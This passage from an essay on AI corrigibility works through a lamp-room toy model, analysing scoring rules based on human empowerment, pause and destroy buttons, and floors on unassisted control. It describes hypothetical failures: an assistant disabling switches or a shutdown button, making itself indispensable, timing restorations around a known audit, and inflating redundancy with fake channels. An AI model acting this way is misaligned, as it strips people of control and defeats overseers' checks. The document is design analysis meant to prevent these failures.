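How high it must be depends on what the assistant could gain by pruning. Suppose removing the switches raises T by g bits and cuts A to 0. Keeping them scores (1 − w)T + wA, and removing them scores (1 − w)(T + g). Keeping them is better when wA > (1 − w)g, which rearranges to

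w > g / (g + A).

For a gain of 0.05 bits and three working switches, w must be more than 0.05/3.05, or 1.6%. A weight of 1% is therefore too small to stop the assistant from removing the switches for a gain of a twentieth of a bit. Larger gains and weaker backups require more:

| Gain from pruning | Weight needed, three switches (A = 3) | Weight needed, one master off-switch (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
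| 0.05 bits | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.17 bits (a ninth arrangement) | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1 bit (twice as many arrangements) | 25% | 50% |

Weights this large are easier to reach than they look, because a permanent failure affects every later step. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of failing for good at each step, and a discount of 0.99 makes each step count slightly less than the one before. The assistant is still working at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ, and that step has a weight of 0.99ᵗ. The working world's share of the total weight is

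Σ (0.99ᵗ × 0.99ᵗ) / Σ 0.99ᵗ = 50.25 / 100,

so the world without the assistant gets 49.75%. Losing the switches at the start now costs 1.49 bits, and pruning pays only if it multiplies the number of arrangements by nearly eight. Heitzig and Potham ask for a failure rate above one minus the robot's discount, which in this example is 1%. For permanent failures, their condition therefore puts about half the weight or more on a world without the robot. If every breakdown lasted only one step, the same rate would give that world a weight of about 1%.

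Their full formula is also harsher than an average in bits, because it gives extra weight to moments when people have little power. For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, it averages 2^(−power), with power measured in bits, so 3 bits contribute 1/8 and 0 bits contribute 1. With a 1% weight on failure, the penalty for losing the switches is then 0.10 bits instead of 0.03, and a 0.5% weight is enough to outweigh a gain of 0.05 bits.

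An assistant that plans for frequent failure will be less useful if it turns out to be reliable. If it assumes a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step, it will estimate only a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job, so it would favour short jobs and jobs that the person could finish alone. It would also get only half credit for anything that it alone can do, such as dimming the lamps.

The assistant can exploit a narrow definition of failure. The wrapper stops only "the robot", so if the assistant has installed a second program that also takes requests, it keeps working in the failed world. The person then appears to have 3 bits without the assistant, even though the switches are gone. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) avoid this problem in their own model of shutdown by counting a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have also stopped.

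### Planning for the assistant to turn hostile

Heitzig and Potham's appendix also covers a robot that keeps running but becomes corrupted. The designer adds a flag that can switch on at any step and then stays on. While the flag is on, human power counts as negative, so the corrupted robot in the model tries to minimise it. The sound robot still counts human power as positive when it evaluates that future, so it prefers to leave the world in a state where a hostile version of itself could do little damage. The appendix also mentions a milder version in which the robot starts to act at random.

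This hedge protects different things than the failure hedge does. If the assistant can disable the wall switches in a moment, a corrupted assistant would do so at once, leaving the person with nothing even if the assistant had kept the switches before it was corrupted. The corruption hedge alone therefore gives the assistant almost no reason to keep switches it can reach. But if the switches are behind a panel the assistant cannot open, the person still has 3 bits after the corruption, provided the assistant cannot override the switches some other way. At a weight of 1%, moving the switches behind the panel is worth about 0.03 bits.

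A designer would probably want both hedges, since the failure hedge protects switches within the assistant's reach and the corruption hedge rewards the assistant for putting switches out of its reach. But an assistant that cannot reach the switches also cannot repair them. The assistant may also turn down useful powers, such as holding the front-door key, because a hostile successor would have them too.

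### The pause button

People can also stop an assistant on purpose. In Heitzig and Potham's toy case of a pause button and a destroy button, the person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it is paused. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because pausing or not pausing is itself a choice. Let p be the chance that the person pauses the robot at each step and γ the robot's discount. When x and y are both large, the robot leaves the pause button working if

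pγ(y − x) < 1.

The left side is roughly the power the person can expect to lose through pausing, and the right side is the 1 bit that the button adds. In an example with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham found that the robot leaves the pause button working when p is below about 1 in 11.

The robot can respond to this trade-off by preserving the person's alternatives. If those alternatives raise x to 99, the condition holds however often the person pauses. The robot can also disable the button. A person with a working button and perfect alternatives has y + 1 bits at all times, and a person with a disabled button has y. Keeping the button working and the alternatives intact is therefore worth at most 1 bit more than disabling the button. If pruning the alternatives would raise y by more than 1 bit, the robot does better by pruning them and disabling the button. The failure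 hedge makes this less attractive, because the robot cannot remove the chance of failure that the designer has written into its model.

Preserving alternatives does less to protect the destroy button. Even when the person would lose no other power, the robot leaves that button working only if the chance that it will be used is below about 1% per step. With a gap of 10 bits and a 5% chance of pausing, the limit is about 0.1%.

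Heitzig and Potham treat p as fixed, but someone who depends heavily on a robot will rarely pause it. If the gap grows to 50 bits and p falls to 0.5%, the left side of the condition is only about 0.25, so the robot can safely leave the button working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations in this position, which keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. Carey and Everitt note that an obedient agent can likewise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A working pause button is therefore weak evidence that a person is free to use it.

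A designer can more directly remove the motive for blocking the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates. In navigation puzzles and coding tests, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when nobody changed anything. But an assistant scored as if nobody could shut it down gets no credit for what the person could do after a shutdown, so a designer would still have to write the hedge against failure into the original goal.

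### Scoring only what the person can do alone

Raising the weight on failure to 100% gives the unassisted-only score. Losing the switches then lowers the score by the full 3 bits, and no gain in total empowerment can offset that, because g/(g + A) is always below 1.

Besides having no reason to obey, the assistant can now obstruct the person without lowering its score. The score is calculated as if the assistant does nothing, so it doesn't reflect what the assistant actually does. If the assistant turns every lamp off again as soon as the person lights it, the person's real empowerment is 0 bits, but the score is still 3. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a related general result, that an agent can respond to human control without benefiting anyone and can benefit people without responding to their control.

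Refusing to help can raise the score as well. In Park and colleagues' model, practice preserves skill, so an assistant scored on unassisted empowerment would do best by declining every request. Some kinds of help avoid this conflict between helping and preserving skill. In an experiment Park and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on exams they later took without it, but students who got hints instead of answers showed no such decline.

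A middle option is to count control through the assistant only when the assistant has promised it. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model a person who expects the worst action that the robot has not publicly ruled out. Without switches, this person sees no point in asking for a lamp arrangement until the robot promises to obey. The robot therefore has a reason to make such promises, which it lacks under the unassisted-only score. But once it has promised to grant every request, the switches are redundant again.

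### A floor under unassisted empowerment

A floor combines the two aims by having the assistant maximise total empowerment, T, while keeping unassisted empowerment, A, at or above a level F. With F at 3 bits, the assistant may not remove the switches, but it still gains a full bit by learning to dim the lamps.

The choice of F matters greatly because the rule protects nothing above F. If F is 2 bits, the assistant will remove one lamp's switch for any gain, however small. People may therefore end up at the floor, even if the designer meant it as a minimum.

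The floor also has to apply to the right quantity. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure of long-term power as a constraint, for instance by requiring that it never fall over time or never drop below its starting level. That measure includes control through the robot, so in the three-lamp room a perfect assistant could remove the switches without breaking either rule, unless the measure also contained a failure hedge. A rule against any fall would even discourage repairs, since the assistant would then have to keep each repaired switch working.

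Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. If damp ruins the switches and the assistant cannot mend them, every action breaks the rule, so the rule cannot be used to choose between actions. Subtracting a penalty of λ for each bit below the floor avoids this problem. Removing all three switches then incurs a penalty of 3λ, so the assistant removes them only if doing so gains it more than 3λ.

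Nayebi uses a strict order of priority instead of a number. The agent has separate scores for deferring to people, preserving access to its off-switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task, with the task ranked last. A designer could rank unassisted empowerment above the task, so that no gain in convenience would justify reducing it. Without an upper limit on that score, though, the assistant would keep adding to the person's alternatives for as long as it could before doing anything else. Capping the score would make it a minimum requirement again.

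#### Who sets the floor

Carey and Everitt's definition of a "cautious" agent sets a floor: shutting the agent down must leave the person, on average, with at least neutral utility. They prove that an agent benefits the person if it is cautious, always obeys a shutdown request, and makes sure the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.

The neutral level is zero, but Carey and Everitt point out that a designer can shift the utility scale to set zero at any required level. In the lamp room, zero could be the utility of having three working switches or of being in a dark room with no controls. Because this floor applies to utility, the assistant could remove the switches and wire the lamps to stay on whenever it stops. The person would have light, and perhaps enough utility to meet the floor, but 0 bits of control.

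Somebody has to choose the level of the floor, and there is a problem with each candidate. A person who has used an assistant for years may no longer care about the switches and may agree to a floor of zero. The assistant's maker has a commercial reason to set it low. A regulator could require a minimum for a few essentials, such as opening doors and calling for help, but could hardly do so for every household's lamps. It seems most workable to have an outside body set a minimum for essentials and let the person ask for more.

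A separate floor for each service would also be better than a single total in bits. Three toggles that control nothing of interest count as 3 bits, and a capacity-maximising robot preferred a board of such toggles to useful doors. An assistant could install three of them, remove the light switches and still satisfy a floor of 3 bits.

#### How to measure it

The direct way to measure unassisted ability is to take the assistant away and see what people can do. Park and colleagues cite simulator tests in which 38% to 44% of airline pilots failed basic situational awareness tasks after long reliance on automation. The pilots had kept their manual skills fairly well, so a test of manual flying alone would have missed most of the loss. A test of unassisted empowerment likewise has to cover what the assistant normally does.

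A household could run the test by switching the assistant off one evening in thirty and asking the person to set randomly chosen lamp arrangements. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a formula that turns the results into bits. Let P be the fraction of attempts that succeed, N the number of possible goals and K the average number of goals that each outcome satisfies. Capacity is at least

P log₂(PN/K) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − K/N)).

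For the lamps, N is 8 and K is 1. A person who always succeeds scores 3 bits, one who succeeds nine times in ten scores at least 2.25 bits, and one who succeeds half the time scores at least 0.60 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the formula for records of ordinary use. Applying the formula only to evenings without the assistant gives a lower limit on the person's unassisted empowerment.

If the switches work and the person knows how to use them, the person loses no bits on these evenings. If not, they lose 3 bits on one evening in thirty, which lowers the average by 0.1 bits. The evenings also give people practice, and in Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures raised skill 2.7-fold.

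However, a floor ties the assistant's reward to the measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want their formula used only for monitoring, because rewarding a system based on how it measures corrupts the measurement. An assistant that knew the test date could restore the switches the day before and disable them the day after. Someone other than the assistant should therefore choose the test evenings, keep them secret and record the results.

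### Scoring what survives the worst loss

The worst-loss score removes each of the person's channels in turn, calculates the capacity of what remains, and takes the lowest result. It needs no separate floor or estimate of how often channels fail. If the person has both switches and a perfect assistant, removing either one still leaves 3 bits, so the score is 3 bits. If the person has only the assistant, removing it leaves nothing, so the score is 0.

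Eliminating a channel never raises this score if the other channels stay the same, because no capacity in the comparison rises. The score can also reward the assistant for obeying requests. If the assistant ignores them, losing the switches would leave the person with no capacity, so the score is 0 until the assistant starts to obey. A score that counted only what the person can do unassisted would be 3 bits whether or not the assistant obeys.

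However, the worst-loss score gives no credit for abilities that only the assistant has. If the assistant learns to dim the lamps, the number of arrangements doubles, but the score stays at 3 bits because the dimming would be lost without the assistant. The designer could average the worst-loss score with total empowerment, but would then have to choose a weight. With a weight of 1% on the worst-loss score, a gain of 0.05 bits would be enough to justify removing the switches, as in the earlier calculation.

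The score also protects only one spare. Suppose the person has several channels and each gives full control of the lamps:

| Number of channels | After the worst loss of one | After the worst loss of two |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Three | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Two | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| One | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant scored on the loss of one channel could eliminate a rival's product and a helpful neighbour as options without penalty, as long as the switches remained. Scoring it on the loss of two channels protects one more channel.

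A bigger problem is deciding what counts as one channel. Suppose the assistant removes the switches and introduces a second provider that runs the same model on the same server under another name. Removing either provider leaves the other, so the score is still 3 bits, but one fault in the server would leave the person with no control. The assistant could even skip the second provider and list its voice service and phone app as separate channels.

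The designer can respond by grouping channels that would fail together and removing each group as a whole. Both providers then disappear with the server, and the score is correctly 0. But almost everything in a house shares some dependency. If the designer groups channels by their electricity supply, the switches and the assistant disappear together. The score is then 0 with or without the switches, so it gives the assistant no reason to keep them.

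### Real spares and worthless ones

All these designs have to distinguish a useful spare from a worthless one. Plain capacity ignores duplicates. A designer could instead add up the capacity of every channel. The lamp room would then score 6 bits with the switches and 3 without them, which strongly discourages the assistant from removing them. But each extra panel of switches would add another 3 bits, so the assistant could wire ten more panels to the same fuse and raise the score to 36 bits without giving the person anything new.

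While everything works, a panel on the same fuse and an independent one have the same probability table, so any formula that uses only that table scores them equally. To distinguish them, the model must include failures and specify which ones happen together. If the assistant and each independent set of switches visibly fail 1% of the time, the first set adds 0.0297 bits to the person's capacity and a second adds 0.0003. A copy that always fails together with the first set adds nothing. The assistant then has little reason to fill the house with panels, but also very little reason to protect a second independent set.

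This approach needs a complete list of possible failures. If the list omits the shared fuse, the assistant gets credit for worthless panels, and if it omits the maker's bankruptcy, a rival's product looks less useful than it is. Hedging against breakdowns also gives no weight to privacy or independence, so an assistant that never breaks down could still remove the switches of someone who would rather not ask it for light.
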